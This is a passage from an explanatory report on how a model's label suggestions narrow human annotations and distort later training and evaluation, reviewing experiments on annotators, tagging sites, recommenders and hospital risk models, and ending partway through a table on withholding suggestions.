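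The other test was whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model, which OpenAI had presumably trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, it did at all three switches the researchers could study. The results were weaker on other measures, especially for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, where the diversity of topics may even have increased (*p* = 0.06). They also analysed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between people, languages and dates. All six estimates of an update's effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

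A downward turn in diversity at the switch to a new model version is better evidence of a feedback loop than a general decline, because most other influences change gradually. But a new version differs from the old one in more than its training data. If it is better at coding, people may ask it more coding questions, and their messages will become more alike without any loop. The data also have a four-month gap for GPT-4, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the new training data came from users. The measure covers only the topics people choose, which could narrow while their opinions stay just as varied.

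Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early and say they do not know why the drops occurred. They propose randomised experiments, such as a browser extension that changes what a chatbot shows to some of its users.

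## What happens to labels when suggestions are shown or withheld

Qiu and colleagues propose an experiment that would follow a whole feedback loop. Researchers have already run simpler experiments on a single round of labelling, in which people label some cases with suggestions and some without. Agreement usually rises when people see suggestions. It is harder to establish whether the labels also improve, and several of these studies could not have shown whether they did.

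### Reviewing a model's tags

Schroeder and colleagues, whose vaccine quotations illustrated how suggestions can make a rare label common, compared three ways of showing suggestions with a control group that saw none. They recruited 410 online workers, who produced over 7,000 annotations. (The published version of the paper counts 350 workers.) The main dataset was the vaccine quotations, all from New York, with a list of 20 possible tags. Five workers read each quotation and ticked every tag that applied, and each worker took part in only one condition. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and appeared in one of three forms:

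- a line of text under the quotation, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same line, with a note that the tags came from AI
- tags already highlighted on the answer form.

The researchers then counted how many of GPT-4's tags the workers had also chosen.

| Workers who had to choose the tag | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
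| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the tags in advance had the strongest effect on unanimity, which reached 38%.

A majority vote can guard against one careless reviewer, but it does little when every reviewer has seen the same suggestion, and it can amplify the suggestion's effect. Suppose each worker, answering independently, has a 30% chance of choosing a certain tag unprompted. The chance that at least three out of five choose it is 16%. If the model suggests the tag and 40% of workers follow the suggestion while the rest answer as before, the share choosing it rises to 58%, and the chance of a majority rises to 65%. The suggestion therefore adds 28 percentage points to the tag's expected share of individual answers and 49 points to its chance of becoming the final label.

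Voting also raises agreement when nobody has seen a suggestion. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), replacing individual human coders' labels with the majority label of three coders raised agreement between language models and people by an average of 0.08 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. According to the paper, the vote may override defensible minority readings.

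The workers who saw suggestions were no faster. They spent 66 to 91 seconds on each New York quotation, compared with 54 seconds in the control group, though the comparison is slightly unfair because they also answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the other workers. Reviewers who are asked whether such a tool helps them will therefore probably say that it does.

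### Testing a model on labels it influenced

Schroeder and colleagues also graded the models against the workers' majority labels, using the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's tags that are right with the share of the right tags that it finds. GPT-4's tags scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. When the researchers repeated the exercise with Llama 3.1 70B, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

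The increase was generally larger for tags on which GPT-4 and the workers had disagreed most. The score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "health education and support" but stayed at 0.81 for "discussion of post-pandemic future". GPT-4 may have understood the health tag differently from the workers, who then adopted its understanding. If so, counts of that tag in the assisted data would reflect GPT-4's idea of health education, not the workers'.

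Comparing the two models' tags would not have revealed the problem, because the models agreed more with each other than either did with the unassisted workers. Llama's tags scored 0.62 when GPT-4's tags were the answer key.

This matters when a team is choosing a replacement model. Suppose the help-desk tool picks the wrong category for 20 of 100 clear-cut tickets. Agents follow its suggestions 60% of the time and are otherwise always right. The log will then be correct for the 80 tickets the tool got right and for 8 of the other 20, while the remaining 12 will carry the tool's mistakes. Tested on this log, the old model scores 92% and a perfect new model scores 88%, so the team keeps the old one.

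The workers' unassisted labels are also an imperfect standard. The workers agreed only modestly with one another, and a person scanning 20 tags can easily miss one that applies. Some of the tags GPT-4 added may have been good ones. The experiment is strong evidence that the labels moved towards the model's suggestions, but it doesn't show how many of those changes were mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues also note that crowd workers may be unusually easy to influence, and that people who know the subject or the community might resist more.

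### The same people with and without suggestions

If separate groups label with and without suggestions, their labels may differ because the groups differed to begin with. Having the same people label some cases with suggestions and some without avoids this problem. *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) used this design with social media comments about the housing market. Annotators marked how concerned each commenter was, which factors affected affordability, and what the commenter thought made things better or worse. They labelled one set of comments on their own, then corrected a language model's labels for another set.

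Annotators agreed much more in the second round. The mix of labels also changed significantly, as did the combinations in which labels appeared together. The model's own labels showed no similar shift between the two sets of comments, which makes it less likely that differences in the comments caused these changes. Practice is harder to rule out, because the annotators always worked unassisted first. People who have already labelled one batch together may agree more on the next, whether or not they see suggestions.

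*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) used the opposite order in a much smaller test. Two annotators first checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 texts, and agreed with each other and with the model 70–80% of the time. They then labelled without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to checking the model's labels for the next 160 texts.

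The study had two people and 40 texts, so the true effect could be fairly large even though the measured fall was slight. The order also made an effect harder to detect, because the annotators had already learned how the model tended to label.

The best remedy is to vary the order. The video study by Gutiérrez and colleagues did so, and its results are the most reassuring. The assisted event labels kept nearly all their variety and matched a consensus of human labels about as well as the unassisted ones, scoring about 0.64 in both conditions. Annotation time fell by 23% on average, and 72% of the annotators were faster. The suggestions mostly affected the timing of events, which may leave less room for interpretation than a comment about why houses are expensive.

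Suggestions also saved time in Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, where experts recording events from news reports adopted 60% of the details that an AI had extracted and the extraction took 25% less time. The 60% includes details that the experts would have extracted anyway, but it does suggest that they are not just approving everything. I'd guess the time savings depend on whether checking an answer is quicker than finding one. An expert can look up a name or a date in the article fairly quickly, but deciding whether a quotation expresses "resilience, connection and hope" takes as much thought with a suggestion as without.

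### Suggestions from a model trained by experts

Following a model that has learned from experts could improve non-experts' labels. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. (This is a different Beck from the one who ran the emissions experiment.) They had 21 social science students sort German tweets by whether they supported, opposed, neutrally mentioned or did not mention government measures against Covid-19.

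Four experts had already labelled 200 tweets, and a language model trained on those labels supplied the suggestions. The students worked in three groups of seven. The control group saw no suggestions, and the second group saw suggestions from this model, which stayed unchanged. The third group started with the same model, but in the second round each student got a personal version that was retrained after every ten of that student's labels. Each student labelled 140 new tweets, plus 60 of the experts' tweets as a quality check.

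| | Experts | No suggestions | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 26.5% | 40.1% | 32.7% | 35.2% |
| Neutral comment | 44.5% | 34.6% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Support | 21.5% | 13.3% | 15.5% | 17.3% |
| Opposition | 7.5% | 12.0% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Effective number of labels | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on the quality check | – | 71% | 91% | 83% |

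Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two people. The students' agreement and accuracy come from the 60 check tweets, and their label mix comes from the new tweets.

Both groups with suggestions agreed more and scored higher than the control group. Their label mix was also closer to the experts', with a total variation distance of 0.09 for the fixed model and 0.11 for the retrained one, compared with 0.18 without suggestions. The effective number of labels barely changed.

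The suggestions may have helped, but the quality check greatly overstated the model's accuracy. The check tweets came from the same 200 that the model had learned from, so its suggestions matched the experts' labels 97% of the time in the fixed-model group. On tweets it had not seen, the model was right only 68% of the time, slightly less often than the unassisted students.

A student could therefore have scored very well by copying. If each student copied the suggestion for 77% of the check tweets and did as well as the control group on the rest, their accuracy would be 91%, as observed. If students copied just as often on new tweets, their accuracy there would be about 69%, no better than without the tool.

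The students probably did not copy the suggestions that much. Those in the fixed-model group accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and they corrected many of the model's errors. In 99 cases they changed "neutral comment" to "unrelated". The model seems to have reacted to words such as "measures", for example in a tweet about a Hamburg bar that had fitted a working lock to its door. These corrections are good evidence that the students were reading the tweets, but weaker evidence that they judged the ambiguous tweets independently, because wrong suggestions are much less obvious there.

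Beck, Lee and colleagues also trained a new model on each group's labels for the new tweets. The models trained on assisted labels did at least as well on the expert data as the one trained on unassisted labels. I think this result is only partly convincing, because the suggestions carried information from the expert tweets into the students' labels, and the researchers then tested the new models on those tweets. It does show that some of the experts' judgement reached the students' labels, which was the purpose of the tool.

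In the second round, kappa rose by 0.05 in both groups with suggestions, so retraining the model on each student's answers made no visible difference to agreement. But the groups were too small to settle the question. In the first round, both used the same fixed model, yet their kappas were 0.76 and 0.62. This gap of 0.14 is as large as the improvement reported in the paper's summary, which matches the first-round difference between 0.62 and the control group's 0.48.

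After 40 labels, each student's personal model disagreed with the fixed model on at least ten tweets, and the more a student had corrected, the more that student's model changed. Some students then accepted more suggestions and others accepted fewer. Beck, Lee and colleagues found no general tendency for bias to build up, but they looked for it over only one further round of 70 tweets per student.

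They also removed one student, who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted nearly every suggestion. This is normal in an experiment, but a company that trains on its own log will usually keep the labels of someone like this.

### Tags on public websites

Websites that let people tag things in their own words were suggesting tags long before language models. Suchanek, Vojnovic and Gunawardena (2008), in *Social tags*, studied over 4,000 participants and concluded that suggestions may have induced roughly a third of the tags. In *The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies* (Bollen and Halpin, 2009), most participants said they generally paid no attention to the suggested tags, and only 10% called them helpful. Users' own accounts are therefore a poor way to estimate how much they rely on suggestions.

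Suchanek and colleagues measured this with an *imitation rate*. They calculated it from the share of tags that match the suggestions when people see them and the share that match when people don't, using the formula that gave a reliance of 0.4 for the help-desk agents.

Bollen and Halpin applied it in their own experiment, which randomly assigned 300 people to tag 11 websites with either no suggestions or the seven most popular tags from del.icio.us, a site for saving and sharing bookmarks. In each group, the people who tagged anything (222 in total) added an average of about 33 tags. The suggested tags made up 57% of the tags from people who had seen them and 35% of the tags from people who had not. The imitation rate averaged 0.36, close to the earlier estimate, but ranged from 0.20 to 0.50 across websites.

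The experiment mainly tested whether suggestions explain why a few tags on tagging sites are extremely common and most are rare. This pattern roughly follows a *power law*, in which a tag's frequency falls as a power of its rank. Many researchers had attributed it to imitation, since popular tags appear as suggestions and so become more popular. Dellschaft and Staab had proposed that a user either imitates an earlier tag or draws on background knowledge. Bollen and Halpin found that the pattern appeared even without suggestions, so shared background knowledge was enough to produce it.

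Suggestions changed which tags were common, raising the share of the seven popular tags that reached the experiment's top seven from 52% to 81%. They also shortened the long tail of rare tags. In 2009 Bollen and Halpin reported that tag frequencies followed a power law in both conditions, though the fit was worse with suggestions. In the later journal version, *An experimental analysis of suggestions in collaborative tagging* (2013), they concluded that the power law did not hold when people saw suggestions. For an auditor, a skewed distribution is therefore weak evidence that suggestions influenced the labels, because people also produce one unprompted. Suggestions mainly affect the rare labels and the order of the common ones.

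The experiment showed everyone the same fixed list, so it could not capture the feedback loop in which popular tags are suggested and become more popular over time. The list came from a site that showed suggestions to its users, so some of its tags may have been popular because of earlier suggestions.

Analysing logs from a live site avoids the artificial setting but makes the cause harder to identify. *Influences on Tag Choices in del.icio.us* (Rader and Wash, 2008) examined 30 web pages and the tagging histories of the roughly 12,000 people who had bookmarked them. For each page, it estimated how the odds of choosing a tag changed if other people had already used it on that page, or if the user had already used it elsewhere. The user's own habits had a much stronger effect. For the Library of Congress home page, previous use by the same person multiplied the odds by at least 30. Previous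 use by others clearly raised the odds on only two pages.

This seems to contradict the experiments, but Rader and Wash did not know which tags the site had suggested to whom. They assumed that it tended to suggest tags that were already on the page and in the user's own vocabulary, so they used tags that met both conditions as a stand-in for the actual suggestions. Their model also adjusted for how well each tag suited the page, which could hide some of the influence of a popular suggestion. The site could have answered the question easily if it had recorded where each tag came from. Personal habit and imitation can also both affect the same user, who might reuse favourite tags most of the time and still take a third of their tags from the suggested list.

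Font, Serrà and Serra (2015), in *Analysis of the impact of a tag recommendation system*, studied tag suggestions on Freesound, a large site for sharing sound recordings. They found that users shared more vocabulary, that the vocabulary converged, and that the quality of the annotations partly improved, but the effort of tagging did not clearly fall. A shared vocabulary helps people search for sounds by tag, because a search for "footsteps" will not find a recording tagged only "walking". The harm from losing rare tags depends on whether they were synonyms or carried information that no other tag did.

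### Better labels or copied ones

Copying a suggestion can improve a label. Suppose agents sort tickets into four categories, and each ticket has one correct category. Without suggestions, they choose it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other three. They then start following the tool's suggestions 60% of the time and otherwise work as before.

| | No suggestions | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 70% of the time |
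|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' accuracy | 80% | 86% | 74% |
| Agreement between two agents | 65% | 81% | 74% |

Agreement rises in both cases, but accuracy rises only when the model is better than the agents. The agents copy equally in both, so measuring how much they copy does not show whether the labels have improved. The team also needs to measure the model's accuracy on those tickets against answers from people who never saw its suggestions. Beck, Lee and colleagues had a control group and an expert answer key, which is more than most studies have, but the model had already seen the key.

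With a clean answer key, the tickets that the model got wrong are the most informative. In the example, accuracy on those tickets falls from 80% to 32% when suggestions are shown, while accuracy on the others rises from 80% to 92%. If suggestions worked by reminding agents of a category they had overlooked, accuracy would rise on the tickets that the model got right and stay about the same on the rest. A team could get enough wrong suggestions by deliberately altering a few, as in the emissions experiment, provided someone corrects the tickets afterwards.

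None of this works for the ambiguous batch, which has no answer key. The housing comments and vaccine quotations are closer to this case. The Covid tweets are somewhere in between, since all four experts agreed on the label for only a little over half of them. For such cases, the best available standard is the mix of labels that people give unprompted. If agreement rises above the level in those unprompted labels, information is lost, unless the team has decided that it wants a single convention.

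A team that wants a convention can withhold the suggestion to check whether its agents have learned one. If they still agree, they share a rule they can apply without it. If agreement drops back to its old level, it depended on the suggestion. As with the reference sample, the test should include some agents who are new to the tool.

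## Judging what narrower labels do to the next model

A model trained on labels that suggestions have narrowed may get worse at recognising rare categories, become too confident about ambiguous cases, or serve people with unusual needs less well. Its test scores may also rise without any real improvement if the people who made the test labels saw suggestions too. Inflated scores can hide the other three problems, so a team should deal with the inflation before testing for anything else.

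### Test scores that rise on assisted labels

In the ambiguous help-desk batch, agents' unprompted choices split 50/30/15/5 and reliance is 0.6. A model that always answers "billing" scores 50% on unassisted test labels and 80% on assisted ones. The extra 30 points come from agents who followed its suggestion.

Assisted labels can also make the old model score higher than a better one, as in the earlier example of choosing a replacement. A rival that predicted exactly what each agent would choose unprompted would score only 70% on them, because it would miss half of the 60% of labels that followed the suggestion. Comparing the models' probabilities instead of their top answers does not help. *Log loss* is the average of −log₂ of the probability a model gave to the recorded label, so lower is better.

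| | Unassisted test labels | Assisted test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always answering "billing" | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy of predicting each agent's unprompted choice | 100% | 70% |
| Log loss of forecasting 50/30/15/5 | 1.65 bits | 1.26 bits |
| Log loss of forecasting 80/12/6/2 | 1.97 bits | 0.98 bits |

A forecast of 50/30/15/5 is exactly right for these tickets, yet it scores worse on assisted labels than a forecast that is 30 points too high on billing. GPT-4 scored higher on assisted labels in the vaccine study by Schroeder and colleagues for the same reason.

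Public datasets may have this problem too. Researchers often test recommenders on data from MovieLens, a site that recommends films by *collaborative filtering*, which predicts one person's tastes from those of similar people. Chaney and colleagues point out that such data will probably favour other collaborative-filtering systems, but they did not measure by how much.

Engineers can test for inflation by comparing the same model's scores on the reference sample and on assisted labels from the same week. They must keep the test tickets out of training, and ideally other tickets from the same customers as well. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin, 2026) shows how much this kind of overlap can matter. A model that identifies styles of medieval Hebrew handwriting correctly classified about 97% of pages when the training set included other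 pages from the same manuscripts, but about 54% when the manuscripts were new to it.

### Lost skill on rare labels

Suppose 100 customers want to cancel. Sixty write messages such as "please close my account", and the tool suggests cancellation. The other 40 only hint at it, and the tool suggests billing. Without suggestions, agents would recognise all 100 as cancellations, but at a reliance of 0.6 they accept the billing label for 24 of the 40 hints. The next model learns that such hints usually mean billing and makes the same suggestion. A model trained on unassisted labels could have learned that they mean cancellation.

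The right measure here is *recall*, the share of a label's true cases that the model finds. The retrained model finds 60 of the 100 cancellations, so its recall is 60%. But measured against the assisted log, which contains only 76 cancellations, its recall appears to be 79%.

Estimating recall on a rare label takes a lot of unassisted data. A reference sample of 400 tickets with the usual mix would contain about 20 cancellations. If the model correctly labelled half of them, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 28% to 72%. Narrowing that to ten points either way would take around 100 cancellations, or 2,000 tickets, so the team would have to pool several weeks of tickets.

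Rare labels are hard to learn anyway, so low recall does not prove that the suggestions caused the problem. Engineers can train one model on unassisted labels and another on the same number of assisted labels from the same period, then test both on unassisted tickets that neither has seen. If the model trained on assisted labels does worse, the suggestions are probably the cause.

Overall accuracy can improve while this is happening. In one experiment, Taori and Hashimoto trained an image classifier on 50,000 pictures, half of them dogs, and added 5,000 more in each of 90 rounds. When the model supplied half of the new labels, its accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and the share of pictures it called dogs rose by 0.3 points. When it supplied 80% of the new labels, accuracy rose by only 1.6 points and the dog share rose by 0.8. Accuracy improved because the training set had grown tenfold,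 so both versions of the loop would have seemed beneficial if the researchers had looked only at accuracy.

The extra bias was small there, but not when the task was to label who does what in a photograph. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were labelled female in the dataset, 70% overall. Before any feedback, the first model predicted "female" for 90% of these pictures. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels and 97% when it supplied 80%. Most of the bias therefore came from the first round of training, which a team would miss if it compared each model only with the one before it. Predictions for mostly male activities also became more male, so an average over all activities could have shown little change.

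### Worse service for users with unusual needs

Averages over users can hide harm in the same way. Suppose 5% of the help desk's customers are small firms with unusual contracts. If the new model's accuracy rises from 90% to 91% for everyone else but falls from 50% to 30% for these firms, overall accuracy stays at about 88%.

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among items, with ten new items arriving at each step, to test who gains and who loses. Each item had a fixed value for each user, so they could compare four common kinds of recommender with an ideal one that knew those values. When they trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike than with the ideal one, but the effect faded. When they retrained at every step, users kept becoming more alike without a corresponding gain in the value they received. The users who received the least value, relative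 to the ideal, were generally those whose choices had become most like those of their nearest match.

Inaccurate estimates of users' tastes could both make those users more alike and leave them worse off, so this does not prove that the first effect caused the second. The users also knew about 98% of an item's value before choosing it, so the recommenders could add little information, which makes the lack of a gain less surprising.

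Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2024), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance*, simulated a recommender whose displayed predictions bias the ratings it learns from. Over time its predictions became less accurate, and users consumed items that were less relevant and less diverse. Larger biases did disproportionately more harm.

One reason may be the multiplier in the Taori–Hashimoto bound, 1/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of each prediction error that comes back through the ratings. The multiplier is 1.25 when *b* is 0.2, 1.67 when it is 0.4 and 5 when it is 0.8. Doubling *b* from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore raises the bound on the final error by a third, while doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 triples the bound.

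Zhou and colleagues also found that the bias did more harm to less popular items and to items with less distinctive content. Predictions are probably least accurate for items with few ratings, so they may pull those ratings furthest from people's true opinions. Users who like obscure items would then be among the worst affected.

To check for this kind of harm, a team can calculate reference-sample scores separately for each group of customers. It should define the groups by something that suggestions can't change, such as contract type or ticket language, and not by the recorded category. It can also track results that don't depend on the label, such as how often customers write in again about the same problem.

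### Overconfidence on ambiguous cases

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A model that learns from the assisted labels in the ambiguous batch is not calibrated, because it reports 80% confidence in billing, which is 30 points too high.

To test for overconfidence, a team can sort the model's predictions on the reference sample into bands of similar confidence. In each band, it compares the average confidence with the share of predictions that match the unassisted labels. The average gap across the bands is the *expected calibration error*. One label per ticket is enough for this test if there are many tickets.

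If several people label each ticket, taking a majority vote first can distort a test of the model's confidence. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. If people split 62/25/13, a model that reports 62% confidence in the top answer is exactly right. But the majority vote treats that answer as certain, so the model seems 38 points underconfident.

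Changing the standard for measuring calibration reversed the result of Kohli's comparison. Measured against majority votes, a model trained on majority votes had a calibration error of 0.036, compared with 0.098 for a model trained on the full spread of answers. Measured against the full spread, their errors were 0.090 and 0.031, respectively.

### Training on the spread of answers

The target for a ticket in the ambiguous batch could be the whole 50/30/15/5 split instead of the single label "billing". Researchers call this a *soft label*. A help desk that collects one label per ticket can come close to it without extra labelling. Suppose agents choose label *i* for a share *p*ᵢ of similar tickets, and the model gives it probability *q*ᵢ. The average loss over the individual labels is

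−Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

This is also the loss for training directly on the soft label, and it is smallest when *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ for every label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, use this result to compare the two kinds of training on 10,000 photographs. Training on the votes one at a time worked somewhat better than combining them into a soft label when each photograph had only a few votes, and the two methods did equally well with about 50 votes per photograph. The individual labels have to be unassisted, because a model trained on an 80/12/6/2 mix will learn that mix just as accurately.

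Five recent studies comparing soft labels with single labels give good evidence that soft labels improve a model's confidence estimates, but much weaker evidence that they improve its accuracy. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, calibration error was 0.019 with soft labels and 0.070 with majority votes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) reports that soft labels brought the model's probabilities closer to people's answers on all three datasets tested. The divergence fell by 13% for sentence pairs, 16% for judgements of politeness and 32% for hard-to-classify photographs. The paper gives 32% as the average, but its table implies about 20%. The next table shows the percentage of correct top answers.

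| Study | Task | Single labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Sentence pairs | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | Hard photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh | Photographs | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Naryzhnyi and colleagues | Hebrew script, by page | 54.1% | 50.9–52.2% |

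Singh and colleagues found the only clear gain in accuracy, which was for sentence pairs, but Kohli's stronger model showed no significant gain on the same dataset.

A cheaper technique, *label smoothing*, takes a little weight from the recorded label and shares it equally among all the labels, so every case looks slightly ambiguous. Kohli tested whether this could replace a real spread of answers. With smoothing, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.45 to 0.49, no better than with plain majority votes, compared with 0.64 with soft labels. Heavy smoothing helped on the most ambiguous third of the pairs but more than doubled the error on the clearest third. A model needs varied labels to learn which cases are ambiguous, and suggestions remove that information.

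A model needs more labels to learn which pairs people disagree about than to match the overall spread of answers. About ten answers per pair gave 87% to 95% of the improvement in matching people's answers, but learning where people disagreed took 20 to 50.

Collecting more answers can also improve a model by correcting wrong labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated this effect from the effect of keeping the variation in people's answers. They relabelled images of handwritten digits, then trained some models on the full spread of the new answers (soft labels) and others on their majority vote. With one of their three small networks, soft labels raised accuracy from 69.8% to 73.7% on digits that people disagreed about and from 93.5% to 95.2% on those they agreed about. The gap was less consistent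 with the other two networks. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that the larger benefit of soft labels is better calibration on difficult images.

They also had people relabel some artificial digits whose original soft labels came from a model, and the majority answer differed from the model's for about a third of them. A team therefore can't assume that a model's own probabilities will restore the spread that its suggestions removed. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had language models label texts to estimate quantities such as how much hate speech varies between websites. Using the models' full probabilities instead of their top answers gave better estimates in five of nine comparisons. Once they corrected the estimates with a sample of human labels, the probabilities were better in all nine.

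Soft labels may reduce accuracy when someone needs a single answer. Naryzhnyi and colleagues looked separately at 97 pages whose script an expert had judged to mix styles. The model matched the official label on 44% of these pages after training on single labels and on 24% to 28% after training on soft ones. The pages came from only 16 manuscripts, so the difference could be chance. The official label for a mixed page is also partly arbitrary.

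### Hospital risk scores

In a hospital, a prediction can change what happens to a patient as well as what is recorded. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, the paper that proposed withholding scores from some patients, also analyses what happens when no scores are withheld and each new score replaces the last.

Suppose a patient's risk of a complication is 30% without treatment, and doctors respond to a score of *s* with care that cuts the risk by a fraction *s*. The first score is 30%, so the care reduces the risk to 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 21%. The next model is trained on these outcomes and predicts 21%, so doctors provide less care and the risk rises to 23.7%. After a few more rounds, the score settles at about 23%. This is the correct risk when doctors use the score, but it is too low for a doctor deciding whether the patient can safely go without care.

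If doctors respond more sharply, the score may never settle. Suppose they treat only patients with a score above 20%, and treatment cuts the risk from 30% to 10%. The first score is 30%, so doctors treat these patients and the next score is 10%. They then stop treating them, and the score returns to 30%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* proves that smoother responses can also make the score alternate permanently between two values if they are steep enough. It also gives an example where the method for fitting the score improves but the measured performance falls, so a hospital might reject the better method. The analysis assumes that each score fits its data perfectly and ignores data from earlier rounds, so it shows what can happen but doesn't predict what will happen at any one hospital.

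Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied a loop closer to the help desk's, in which a model's mistakes become labels. They used about 31,000 patient records to train a model that predicts death within 48 hours in intensive care, and simulated retraining it every year. They assumed that after every false alarm, doctors moved the patient to palliative care and the patient died, so the retraining data included deaths that the model's own false alarms had caused.

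Adam and colleagues measured the damage with the *AUC*, the chance that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives. The AUC fell over the years, although such a model can seem stable or even improving when judged by the recorded outcomes. Hospitals often test a model by running it without showing doctors its predictions, but Adam and colleagues point out that this cannot detect the problem, because hidden predictions do not affect care.

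The model that performed best before deployment did not always stay best after retraining. The alarm threshold with the best initial F1 score raised false alarms for 19% of survivors, but a stricter threshold that did so for only 9% gave a better AUC on average after the first few years. With enough data, a four-layer neural network outperformed logistic regression when errors did not feed back into the training data. But when 20% of survivors got false alarms that fed back, the network deteriorated much faster because it could fit the wrong labels more closely. Engineers can therefore compare candidate models by simulating several rounds of retraining, as Adam and colleagues recommend, instead of relying on a single test.

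Assuming that every false alarm comes true is extreme, but the researchers also tried milder versions. In one, the model raised false alarms for 20% of survivors, and half of those alarms became recorded deaths. Another model used a stricter threshold and raised false alarms for only 10%, but all of them became recorded deaths. The two started with about the same number of wrong labels, yet the first deteriorated less. Adam and colleagues attribute this to random corrections removing errors of every kind, while the stricter threshold removed only borderline ones. If they are right, an agent who occasionally corrects any sort of ticket may do more good than a rule that withholds the tool's least certain suggestions.

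Some evidence comes from CHARTwatch, a deployed system that warns staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about patients who may deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. The label error here was in the opposite direction, because a successful alert prevents the deterioration it predicted and so looks like a false alarm.

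The same mechanism can lower a good model's score. In a simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026), the measured AUC dropped significantly as clinicians acted on more of the model's warnings and prevented more of the outcomes, although the model had not changed. Suggestions in a help desk usually raise the measured score, but in a hospital the score can rise or fall, depending on whether acting on a prediction causes the outcome or prevents it.

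Narrower labels can also harm other models that learn from the same records. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research which found that using one hospital model can undermine the assumptions behind that model and others. For example, if a help desk used its category counts to plan staffing, the planning model would overestimate the demand for billing specialists.

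Not retraining a model can also do harm by worsening its calibration. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) found a calibration error of 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 for a model that was never updated.

### When consistent labels help

Narrower labels can also improve the next model if each case has one right answer. In Beck, Lee and colleagues' study, models trained on labels made with a model's suggestions did at least as well as one trained on labels made without them, though the model making the suggestions had learned from experts.

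Whether assisted labels are better depends partly on how much data there is. In the earlier example of tickets with one correct category, agents were right 80% of the time unprompted and 86% of the time with a reliance of 0.6 on a tool that was right 90% of the time. Suppose the tool's mistakes all fall on 10% of the kinds of ticket, and the next model learns the most common label for each kind, breaking ties at random. The table shows how often that model would be right.

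| Labelled tickets of each kind | Unassisted labels | Assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 91% |
| Very many | 100% | 90% |

With only one example of each kind of ticket, the more accurate labels produce the better model. With more data, the agents' scattered mistakes cancel out, but the tool's do not. For the 10% of kinds the tool gets wrong, about 63% of the assisted labels repeat its error, so the next model learns the same error however many tickets it trains on.

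Assisted labels are therefore most useful for a new product or category, when examples are scarce, but that is also when the tool is most likely to be wrong. If it is right for only 70% of the kinds, assisted labels are less accurate than unassisted ones, and the next model does worse with them even when it has only one example of each kind.

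## Changing how feedback is collected, and what that costs

If narrowed labels are harming the next model, a team can start by changing the screen where agents see the suggestions. Some changes keep a suggestion from influencing the answer, while others widen the range of cases and answers that people respond to. Each change takes up agents' time, reduces the number of usable labels or lowers the quality of what users see, and often nobody has measured by how much.

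### Withholding suggestions at random

The reference sample measures lost variation and also supplies unassisted labels. When a ticket's suggestion is withheld, the agent can't anchor on it or leave it in place by default.

Suppose a large help desk handles 10,000 tickets a day and each suggestion saves an agent 20 seconds. Withholding suggestions on 5% of tickets, or 500 a day, adds 10,000 seconds of work, or about 2.8 hours. For a category that makes up 15% of unprompted labels, the standard error of the share estimated from those 500 tickets is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 500), or 1.6 percentage points.

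| Share withheld | Tickets a day | Extra work a day | Standard error after one day | Standard error after five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.6 hours | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
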